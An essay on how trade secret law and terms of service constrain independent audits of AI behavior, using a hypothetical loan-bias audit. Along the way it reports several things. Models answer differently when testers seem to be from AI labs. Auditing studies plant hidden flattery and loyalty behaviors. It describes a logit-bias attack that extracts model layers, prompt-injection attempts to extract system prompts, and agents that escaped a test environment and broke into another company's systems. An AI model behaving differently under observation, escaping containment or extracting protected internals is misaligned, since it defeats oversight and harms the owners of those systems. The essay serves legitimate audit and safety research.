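# Trade Secret Protection and Independent Audits of AI Behavior

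## What an independent audit needs and what developers keep secret

Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. AI developers use this law, along with contracts and nondisclosure, to stop rivals from learning how they build their models. This secrecy conflicts with the needs of independent audits. To find out whether a chatbot treats people unequally or lies to its users, a researcher, journalist or regulator has to test it from outside the company and sometimes has to see material that the company shares with no one. Social media platforms and credit bureaus had the same dispute with outsiders years before companies began selling chatbots.

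A behavior audit is a systematic test of what an AI system does, rather than a review of the developer's paperwork. An independent auditor works outside the developer and decides both the method and the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for checks that rely on deep access to non-public information, and uses "assessment" for the wider family. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) applies "audit" to outside testing in general. The wider sense suits the legal questions better, because a professor with an ordinary account and no agreement with the developer is as exposed to a lawsuit as anyone.

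That professor is running an uninvited audit, which uses ordinary public access and lacks the developer's consent. An invited audit takes place under an agreement with the developer, usually with access that the public lacks. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers do give auditors more access, they tend to use one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what gets published.

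The one real advantage of uninvited audits is surprise. A developer that knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. The model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but many auditors are looking for small effects.

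### A test of loan advice

A team that suspects a chatbot of changing its loan advice based on the applicant's name can test this with applications that list the same income, debts and credit history. The team puts names typical of one ethnic group on half of the applications and names typical of another on the rest, then asks the chatbot whether a lender should approve each one. The method comes from labor economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés and got more callbacks for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts.

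Suppose the true approval rates are 50% for one group and 48% for the other. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions, where *n* is the number of prompts per group:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two approval rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The first *z* sets the risk of a false alarm, and the second sets the power, meaning the chance of catching a difference that really exists. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the table in the *Statistical primer* on sample size gives 1.960 and 0.842. So:

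$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2 \times (0.2500+0.2496)}{(0.02)^2} \approx 9{,}806$$

That is about 9,800 prompts per group, or 19,600 in all. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts. A gap of 50% against 65% needs only 167 per group. A two-point gap is still worth finding because it means 20,000 fewer approvals for every million applicants in the disfavored group.

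The formula optimistically assumes that all answers are independent. If the team uses each name in 20 prompts, and answers under the same name correlate slightly (a coefficient of 0.05), the standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1.95, to more than 38,000. Sending every application under both names can reduce that number, because differences between applications then cancel out, but the team still needs thousands of prompts.

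Typing the 19,600 prompts by hand, at one a minute, would take one person about 327 hours, or eight full working weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so the team writes a script to send the prompts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites even larger audits of this kind, including one on hiring and pay with more than 750,000 prompts and another, by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million. Automation also matters legally, because many of the rules an auditor might break apply to automated requests.

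*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes a real audit similar to the imaginary one. It sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using résumés, consumer credit files and emergency-room cases that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, though for loans the ranking test was too coarse to rule out a penalty of the size reported in an earlier study. When the models saw identical applications side by side under different names, they ranked them equal every time. But when asked openly what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases, and a test that obvious yields no information about preference. The researchers had to disguise the comparison by mixing in applications of varying quality, which requires more prompts.

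### What each kind of access reveals

The standard terms for an auditor's level of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), its gradients (which show how the output would shift if the input changed a little) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results. When the paper appeared, almost all the outside audits that developers had publicly agreed to were black-box. The paper was partly a response to industry lobbying, such as Google's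 2021 claim to the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code.

Google's argument has merit for some questions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups. They then trained "probes", small neural networks standing in for the auditor, to estimate each gap from the classifier's responses to between 4 and 100 queries. With all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 would mean approving everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These classifiers had five inputs each and were much simpler than a chatbot, but the explanation applies to both. A gap between groups is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone and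 mainly needs more of them. The loan team could therefore do its basic measurement without access to the model's weights.

Black-box testing, in which an auditor can only query the system, can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but no finite number of queries can rule one out. Almost any list of test prompts will miss a failure that only a rare phrase triggers. The auditor also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the developer's filters. Asking a chatbot why it turned down an applicant doesn't solve the problem, because models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, as Casper and colleagues note.

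In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Detectors given only the model's yes or no stayed at about 0.50, however much data and computing power they had. In this setup, a developer that recognized the loan team's traffic could feed it doctored answers, and the team would have no statistical way to notice. Access to the raw score behind the yes or no added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06 and the first layer 0.05. The total of roughly 0.69 is a real improvement, but detection at that level is still poor.

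White-box access should also help auditors detect a model's lies, but the evidence is more mixed than the 2024 paper's title suggests. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any internal layer scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single layer scored 0.92. Combining the larger dataset with access to one layer raised the score to 0.98, and access to more layers added almost nothing. However, auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie to train on, and on kinds the probes had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and more access lowered the score for some kinds.

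Searching for an unknown flaw is a different task. In an "auditing game" that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had planted in the model, and a team with only public-style access failed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which an AI agent investigated 56 models carrying 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools for reading internals helped with some models and did little or nothing for others. One, which shifts the model's activations toward "honesty", lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

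I don't read that as a failure of white-box auditing, because the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it.

The best black-box tools also require control over the raw text that goes into the model. An ordinary chat window does not offer this, so members of the public can't use them there.

White-box access would mostly help the loan team investigate causes. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar case, a model that panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample answers. The team could run the same check for names, although a model can encode a name's ethnic associations without using them in its decision. Gradients would let the team search for the wording that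 produces the widest gap instead of guessing.

Neither queries nor weights show what the developer knew, so the auditor also needs access to documents and people. Internal test results might show that the company found the name gap before launch and released the chatbot anyway, and training records might trace the gap to a skewed group of human raters. Logs would show what happened to real applicants. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes logs and system prompts (a company's standing instructions placed before every conversation) as grey-box material, typically held by a business that deploys someone else's model. A bank running the loan chatbot would have them. According to the paper, an outside regulator usually has only black-box access.

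Documents alone are not enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." Brundage and colleagues also want staff interviews, along with governance records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) pairs each increase in model access with an increase in information, from "minimal" to "comprehensive".

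### What developers guard, and why

Developers withhold nearly everything that auditors want. Weights are the clearest case, because anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept that a leak through an auditor could cause a developer to lose its trade secrets and put the public at risk. They add that employees may be a bigger risk to know-how than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

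Developers also keep their training data and methods secret. A rival that learns which data and methods worked can skip the failed experiments, and preventing this free-riding is the classic reason for secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year, partly because the indicators were tougher. Still, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training data, training compute and the use and impact of models after release as the most opaque areas.

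System prompts are short, and a competitor can reuse them word for word. Internal test results can embarrass a company, but a better reason for withholding some of them is that details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon are dangerous.

Developers also hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers see at most a summary of its Claude models' reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking*, the guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists "preventing misuse" as a benefit of the summaries. In 2024, OpenAI openly listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding raw reasoning, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). This is a loss for the loan team, because the raw reasoning might mention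 the applicant's name and a summary might leave it out.

The misuse developers worry about is mostly distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. These are the companies' own accusations, but the worry behind them is reasonable because even black-box access can reveal information about a model. Goyal and colleagues point out that researchers have used public interfaces to work out hidden characteristics of models and to extract training data.

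Anthropic's description of a distillation attack also fits independent audits fairly well. The warning signs include huge volume in a few narrow areas and highly repetitive prompts, with variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. The loan audit consists of 19,600 near-identical prompts about one subject. It uses far fewer accounts than a distillation attack and asks for something of little training value, but an automated filter may flag it before anyone checks for these differences.

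The general case for trade secrecy is that useful information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so firms would invest less in it if rivals could take it. Legal protection also lets a firm share what it knows with employees and suppliers without spending heavily on security. Unlike a patent, this protection requires no publication, and it lasts as long as the information stays secret.

### How secrecy gets in an auditor's way

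If the loan team tests uninvited, it could face legal claims before it has any results. The developer may claim that the team took trade secrets, broke the terms of service or gained access without authorization. Even a weak claim costs money to defend, so the risk of liability is an obstacle to testing.

A developer can also refuse access. Unless a law requires it to open its records, it can withhold the weights, the raw reasoning and the test results, and the team can examine only what the public product shows.

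A developer that agrees to an audit can use the agreement to control what the auditors publish. In 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation and had six days at OpenAI's offices. Under the terms Goyal and colleagues describe, the investigators had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

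## When testing a model counts as taking a trade secret

Measuring how a public chatbot treats loan applicants is unlikely to count as taking a trade secret. The risk begins when a tester lies to get access or tries to obtain what produces the answers, such as the hidden instructions or the weights. Courts have ruled on few disputes of this kind, so this prediction is based on the wording of the statutes and on cases about older kinds of software.

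The main US statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. State laws also apply, and nearly all of them follow a model text called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. A developer that sues under the federal act must show that it owns a trade secret, that the tester misappropriated it, and that the secret relates to a product in interstate or foreign commerce. Any commercial chatbot meets the last condition, so the dispute is over the first two.

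### What qualifies as a secret

The definition of a trade secret in Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers almost any business or technical information that its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep secret and that has "independent economic value" because it is secret. Information that others can readily find out by proper means does not qualify.

Most of what developers hide can meet this test. In testimony to Congress, John Villasenor, who teaches law and engineering at UCLA, listed algorithms, source code, design documents, the selection of training data, and what a company learns in testing about how to improve its system (Villasenor, 2025, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*). So at least some of the internal test results the loan team wants to see are probably trade secrets.

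The gap between the two groups of names is a much weaker candidate. Any customer who sends enough prompts can measure it, and a rival AI company could do so in an afternoon, so it looks readily ascertainable. It is also hard to take reasonable measures to hide a behavior while selling access to it. Brian Nolan, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Law360 that OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, could point to its terms of use and its monitoring as protective measures (Law360, 2025, *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works*). But terms that forbid users from extracting hidden instructions do not require them to keep ordinary answers confidential.

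Economic value is harder to assess. The developer could lose customers if the gap became public, but the statute counts only value that comes from keeping the information from people who could profit by it. A rival can't build a better product from the fact that someone else's chatbot disfavors certain names, though it could use that fact in its advertising. Companies do claim similar information as trade secrets. When IBM sued its former diversity chief in 2018 to stop her from joining Microsoft, its alleged secrets included nonpublic diversity data. A developer would have a better case for its diagnosis of the gap, because a rival that knew which training choices caused the gap could avoid them.

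Ownership is also in question, because the developer may not know that the gap exists. Villasenor argues that a company can own a secret it does not understand. He imagines an employee who has an AI system describe an algorithm the system has developed, leaves the company without reading the description, and then uses it to build a competing product. It would make little sense if the company could not sue. The statutory definition supports him, since it refers only to what outsiders don't know. But Villasenor adds that a company has to describe its secret to sue over it, and can't simply claim whatever its system is doing. A developer that learned of the name gap from the loan team's report would have to explain how it had been protecting that information all along.

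### What counts as taking it

Under the act, a person misappropriates a secret if they acquire it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. Disclosing or using a secret without consent also counts if the person got it by improper means, got it from someone who did, or learned it under a duty to keep it secret. Someone who learns a secret by mistake can also be liable for disclosing it if they realize the mistake before materially changing their position.

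Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking or inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy. They exclude "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Every state's trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, even of products that contain secrets, according to the ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in a handbook for lawyers. Only people who actually reverse engineered the secret can use this defense. If a defendant argues that the secret *could* have been reverse engineered, prosecutors can cite *Telerate v. Caro*, a 1988 case quoted in the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, in which the test was whether getting at the secret required improper means.

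"Misrepresentation" is the word on the list that should worry auditors, because audits often use invented people. Typing an imaginary loan application into a public chatbot is harmless in this respect, since the developer gives that answer to everybody. Claiming to be a bank to get access to a product reserved for banks is riskier, particularly if the product reveals something the developer shows only to banks under a confidentiality agreement.

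Courts do enforce the misappropriation requirement in AI cases. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time, this time without leave to amend. xAI had accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal confidential information. Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). An academic auditor is neither a competitor nor a former employee, the two groups against which such suits are used, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

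An auditor who loses faces an injunction and damages, plus additional damages of up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was willful and malicious. The act also lets a judge order a developer that sues in bad faith to pay the auditor's legal fees, but the auditor has to fund the defense first.

### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

Developers commonly ban reverse engineering in their terms of service. If the loan team agreed to such a ban and broke it, the developer could sue for breach of contract. The developer could also have a trade secret claim if the breach makes reverse engineering an improper means, but whether it does is disputed.

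Some California authority is against the developer. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a company had allegedly downloaded a trial version of a rival's software, accepted a license that banned reverse engineering, and reverse engineered the software anyway. The federal court dismissed the California trade secret claim, treating the alleged breach of the license as a contract matter. In a separate opinion in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court had similarly doubted whether a consumer form contract could change the statutory meaning of "improper means."

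The best-known case supporting developers, *K&G Oil Tool v. G&G Fishing Tool* (1958), predates both statutes. A company rented a device for retrieving metal from oil wells, promised not to take it apart, then took it apart and built a copy. The Texas Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the company. The official commentary on the Uniform Act also gives developers some help, because it requires a reverse engineer to obtain the product by fair and honest means, such as buying it on the open market.

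These cases can be reconciled, because the Texas companies had a direct deal over a specific device, whereas the California dispute involved a standard license that anyone could accept with a click. The wording of the federal act also favors the narrower view. It lists breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy" among improper means, and promising not to study a product is different from promising to keep its secrets. A developer can argue that reverse engineering must itself be lawful, since the exclusion ends with "any other *lawful* means", but breaking a contract is not normally unlawful in that sense.

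Whether breaching a developer's terms of service counts as "improper means" matters because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Trade secret liability can reach a newspaper that never saw the terms, if it had reason to know how its source got the information. If a form contract could define improper means, every developer could extend its terms to people who never agreed to them.

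### The European rule

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret much as US law does, but deals with reverse engineering more explicitly. Its chapter on the *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets* makes it lawful to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public, or one in the lawful possession of someone "free from any legally valid duty to limit the acquisition" of the secret.

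It is unclear whether that last condition also applies to publicly available products. Read literally, it restricts only the person who possesses the product, so anyone may study what is on public sale. But recital 16, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, treats reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though it adds that the law can limit the freedom to make such agreements. A European developer with a valid contractual ban on reverse engineering therefore has a firmer textual basis for a trade secret claim than an American developer does. Legalblog.ie's *EU & Trade Secrets* explains that using or disclosing a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use is also unlawful, so the loan team would have to keep any valid promise to limit use even if it acquired the secret lawfully.

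The directive gives auditors more protection when they publish. Article 5 requires courts to reject a claim if the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression and information, including freedom of the media. Courts must also reject a claim if the defendant did so to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided that the defendant acted to protect the general public interest. Discrimination by ethnic origin in services to the public is illegal across the EU, so a report on the loan gap fits that exception well. Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but they can't remove the Article 5 exceptions. Article 3 also protects acquisition or disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows, according to IPPT's *Trade Secrets*, a guide to the directive.

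The US act has no exception of that breadth. It does protect certain confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, which matter mostly to employees.

### Public pieces of a secret whole

One American case gives auditors reason to consider the number of queries they send. Compulife, a company that sells life insurance quotes, kept a database of premiums and let the public look up individual quotes for free on a website. Competitors hired a programmer whose bot requested quotes for every combination of customer details in two ZIP codes and collected more than 43 million quotes over four days.

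In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected the trial judge's holding that nobody could misappropriate publicly available quotes, and sent the case back. It reasoned that the database as a whole could still be a secret even though each quote was public, and that a bot could copy far more of it than any human visitor. After a second trial, the judge found misappropriation, and the appeals court affirmed in 2024.

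A developer could make the same argument about distillation, since each answer is public but millions of them let a rival reproduce much of what the model can do. The analogy is imperfect because Compulife's competitors copied entries from an existing database, whereas a chatbot generates each answer on request. The argument is even weaker against an audit. The loan team would hold 19,600 verdicts on invented applicants, and nobody could rebuild the chatbot from those. The number of answers doesn't settle the question by itself. The largest bias audit mentioned earlier used 14.8 million prompts, about a third the size of the copying in Compulife, and its answers would still be a poor substitute for the models it tested.

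### The OpenEvidence suits

US courts have come closest to the question of prompting in a set of lawsuits by OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. It alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer had registered with an invalid provider number and then tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt with disguised requests, which lawyers call prompt injection. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) said the system prompt represented the model's underlying algorithms.

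Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) set out nearly every defense an auditor might want. It argued that the case concerned a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot had refused to reveal anything. It also argued that OpenEvidence had not shown its system prompt to the court, even under seal, and had relied instead on metaphors such as "brain" and "crown jewel", and that other companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. Finally, it argued that the federal act covers acquiring a secret, not trying to acquire one. That last argument is strong against a claim for damages, but courts can also issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation. As for the false number, Pathway replied that its officer was a licensed Canadian doctor who had no US number to give, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had done much the same on Pathway's site.

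No judge ruled on any of this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Doximity, a US company that OpenEvidence was suing separately, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to pursue the allegations elsewhere.

In the Doximity case, which went further, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives and staff of impersonating doctors and trying to extract the system prompt. According to the law firm Steptoe, the defendants admitted causing queries about a system prompt, but argued that information they had sought by asking a chatbot that anyone could ask was not secret. OpenEvidence then amended its complaint, dropping the trade secret claim but keeping others, including breach of contract and computer fraud. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let the remaining claims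 on both sides proceed, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*. The companies settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence, so whether prompt injection is an improper means remains undecided.

The conduct alleged in OpenEvidence's third suit, against Veracity Health, is closer in form to an audit. OpenEvidence accused the defendants of sending more than 600 tailored questions and using the answers to build an imitation, but it made no trade secret claim. Steptoe suggests this may be because outsiders can observe a model's answers and overall behavior. That case also settled, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

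OpenEvidence may have dropped the claim for reasons unrelated to its merits, so the decision is only weak evidence that such claims fail. But the companies it sued were direct competitors that had allegedly used false credentials to seek hidden instructions, which is far worse conduct than a typical audit involves. If the trade secret claim seemed dispensable there, it should worry the loan team less than the contract claim.

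A system prompt could still qualify as a trade secret in a case with stronger facts. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details can qualify if the model freely provides them, and the answer should depend on how easily users can get them. A prompt is hard to call secret if the chatbot recites it to anyone who asks. The claim is much stronger if the chatbot reveals the prompt only after someone defeats its filters, because the law requires only reasonable protection.

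### Selling a model and keeping it secret

*Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too*, a 2025 article by the law professor Camilla Hrdy, examines how a company can sell an information product to the public and still keep the underlying information secret. Selling a product reveals whatever buyers can see by using it, and trade secret law lets them work out more by studying it. Long before chatbots, software companies dealt with this problem by shipping programs in a form that humans can barely read. AI companies go further and keep the model on their own servers, so customers never hold a copy. Hrdy notes that companies also use contract terms to try to forbid the study that trade secret law allows.

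This arrangement can keep weights and training methods secret even with a billion users, but it does little to keep the model's behavior secret. In *Broker Genius v. Zalta* (2017), a federal judge in New York refused to protect features of a ticket-pricing program because the company had shown them to customers without binding those customers to confidentiality. A chatbot's tendency to approve one group of names more often is similar, although no single customer can see it. David Almeling, a trade secret lawyer at O'Melveny & Myers, told Law360 that any part of an AI system can qualify as a trade secret, including its inputs and outputs. That is true of a model that a company uses only internally, but it is much harder to defend for answers that the company sells to the public.

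Keeping the model on a server does not fully protect the internals either. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered an exact piece of several commercial models through their ordinary paid interfaces. To choose its next word, or token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, called *h*. It then multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, the model's last layer, to get a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary:

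$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens, but *d* may be only a thousand or two. If an outsider collects the score lists for *n* different prompts and puts them side by side in a table *Q*, then:

$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d$$

Here *H* holds the hidden lists for all the prompts. The rank of *Q* is the number of independent columns in it. Once *n* exceeds *d*, the rank stops growing however many prompts the outsider adds, and the value at which it stops reveals the model's hidden width. A standard decomposition of *Q* then yields the last layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

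The interfaces returned the scores of only a few top tokens, but they let customers add a bias to any token. The researchers used this bias to push other tokens into the top few, a handful at a time, and reconstructed the complete list of scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that extracting that model's last layer would cost under $2,000. The last layer is only one of many, and nobody could run a copy of the model with it alone.

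OpenAI approved the extraction of the layers in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards and left the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the paper. Without that permission, OpenAI could have claimed that the researchers took a secret it really had kept hidden. They could have answered that this was plain reverse engineering. They could also have argued that anything available for $20 is readily ascertainable, but that argument is weaker, because the attack took expert research to invent and became cheap only afterwards. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues separately published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width at around the same time, so the width was no longer much of a secret.

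OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI stopped the bias setting from altering the reported scores, which blocked the cheapest version of the attack. Such changes also make auditing harder, since raw scores helped Goyal and colleagues detect a cheating developer.

### The loan audit, step by step

The loan team's queries carry a low trade secret risk because the team asks about fictional applicants and seeks only advice that the developer offers to the public. The risk becomes real if someone on the team adds prompts meant to extract the system prompt, or registers under a false professional identity to reach a restricted version.

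Storing the answers is also low-risk at this scale. *Compulife* would matter more if the team kept a broad collection of outputs that a competitor could train on, especially if the team gave the collection to a competitor. A team that plans to release its data can reduce the risk by publishing the prompts, approval decisions and code, and leaving out long answers that the analysis doesn't need.

The team has to be careful about what it infers. Calculating the gap in approval rates or concluding that the model reacts to names is at most reverse engineering of a public product. But reconstructing the model's last layer, or the exact wording of a hidden instruction about lending, means acquiring something the developer has kept secret. The defense then depends on the argument that breaking a contract does not make the means improper. In the EU, a valid contractual ban would weaken that defense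 further.

Publishing the gap carries little risk, for the same reasons. Publishing extracted internals carries much more, since disclosure can destroy a secret permanently and the developer's losses may be large. Suppose the chatbot prints its confidential lending instructions in an answer without being asked for them. The team did nothing improper to get them, but if it recognizes them as a secret that came out by mistake, posting them word for word could still count as misappropriation under the accident clause. The developer would first have to show that instructions its own product had shown a customer were still secret. The team could lower its legal risk by reporting that the instructions mention names, without reproducing them.

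Leaked documents are riskier than anything the team could learn from ordinary prompts. If an employee breaks a duty of secrecy by sending the team the developer's internal bias tests, the team has reason to know how it got them, and disclosing them may be misappropriation under US law even though the team never signed anything. The First Amendment offers some protection, but courts disagree about how much. In *Ford v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, despite evidence of a trade secret violation, because the order would have been a prior restraint on speech. In *Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not automatically bar an injunction against posting code for decrypting DVDs if the code was a trade secret. An appeals court then threw out the injunction because the code had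 already spread too widely to be a trade secret.

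## Terms of service, suspended accounts and restricted outputs

Anyone who opens an account with an AI developer accepts a contract, and for the loan team that contract is a bigger obstacle than trade secret law. It applies before the first prompt and covers ordinary conduct such as running a script. The developer can enforce it by closing the account, without going to court.

### The terms in force in late 2026

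Developers typically use one contract for the public chatbot and another for the API, the paid interface through which software sends requests. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, forbid ChatGPT users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". The tracking service ConductAtlas found that text still in place in October. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for API customers is looser because it forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the same distinction by banning bots unless they use an API key.

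The loan team can therefore script its 19,600 prompts through either company's API. But the API may not behave like the chatbot that loan applicants use, because the public product has its own system prompt and filters, which could cause a name gap or hide one. Testing that product without breaking the ban on automation would mean typing the prompts by hand, which would take eight weeks.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, applies to both chatbot users and API customers. So does the acceptable use policy that Grok's maker, SpaceXSI (2026; formerly xAI), put into effect on August 14.

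| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Automated requests | Banned in ChatGPT, allowed through the API | Banned in the Claude app, allowed with an API key | Banned if "unauthorized" |
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned | Banned without prior authorization | Banned without written consent, except for an official red team |
| Training models on outputs | Banned if the model competes with OpenAI | Banned for any AI model without prior authorization | Banned for API customers unless their order form allows it |
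| Publishing test results | Research welcome, with a reservation for security and misuse | No specific ban, but chatbot users must not harm the company's reputation | "Performance information" is confidential for API customers |

In May 2024, Google forbade API customers to extract or replicate its underlying models. A 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbids reverse engineering and extends the ban to "any component of the Services", including the underlying data. That wording could cover researchers who test whether a model has memorized private information by prompting it to repeat its training data.

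Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download, and an auditor who runs a model on their own computer has no account to lose. Both companies have also had looser rules on outputs. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, lets people train other models on its outputs, provided that any such model they distribute has a name beginning with "Llama". When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it told API customers they could use the outputs for distillation. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness.

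### Which clauses the loan audit would breach

Running the script in ChatGPT or the Claude app would clearly breach the terms of service. Most of the loan audit complies with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules if it runs through the API. Comparing approval rates doesn't uncover source code or any other component of the model, so it's hard to call the comparison reverse engineering under OpenAI's wording.

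OpenAI forbids people to use outputs about a person to make credit decisions about them, and Anthropic requires a qualified human to review such decisions. These clauses pose little threat to the team's audit, because the applicants are fictional and nobody's credit is at stake.

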